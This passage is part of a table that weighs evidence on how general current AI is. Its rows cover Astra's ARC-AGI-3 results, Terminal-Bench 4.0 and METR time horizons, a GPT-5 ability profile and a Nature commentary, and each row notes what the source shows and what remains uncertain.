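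| Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results | Efficient learning of new, small, rule-based games | Whether this extends to less familiar tasks, and whether Astra keeps what it learns |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 and METR's time horizons | Some long technical tasks are within reach of AI models | Reliability, messier work and projects lasting weeks |
| GPT-5's ability profile from Hendrycks and colleagues | A leading model of 2025 combined excellent mathematics with no long-term memory storage | Which weaknesses remain in Astra |
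| The *Nature* commentary summarised by Daily Nous | Current AI is general by a lenient, performance-based standard | Whether it is superhuman across nearly all cognitive tasks |
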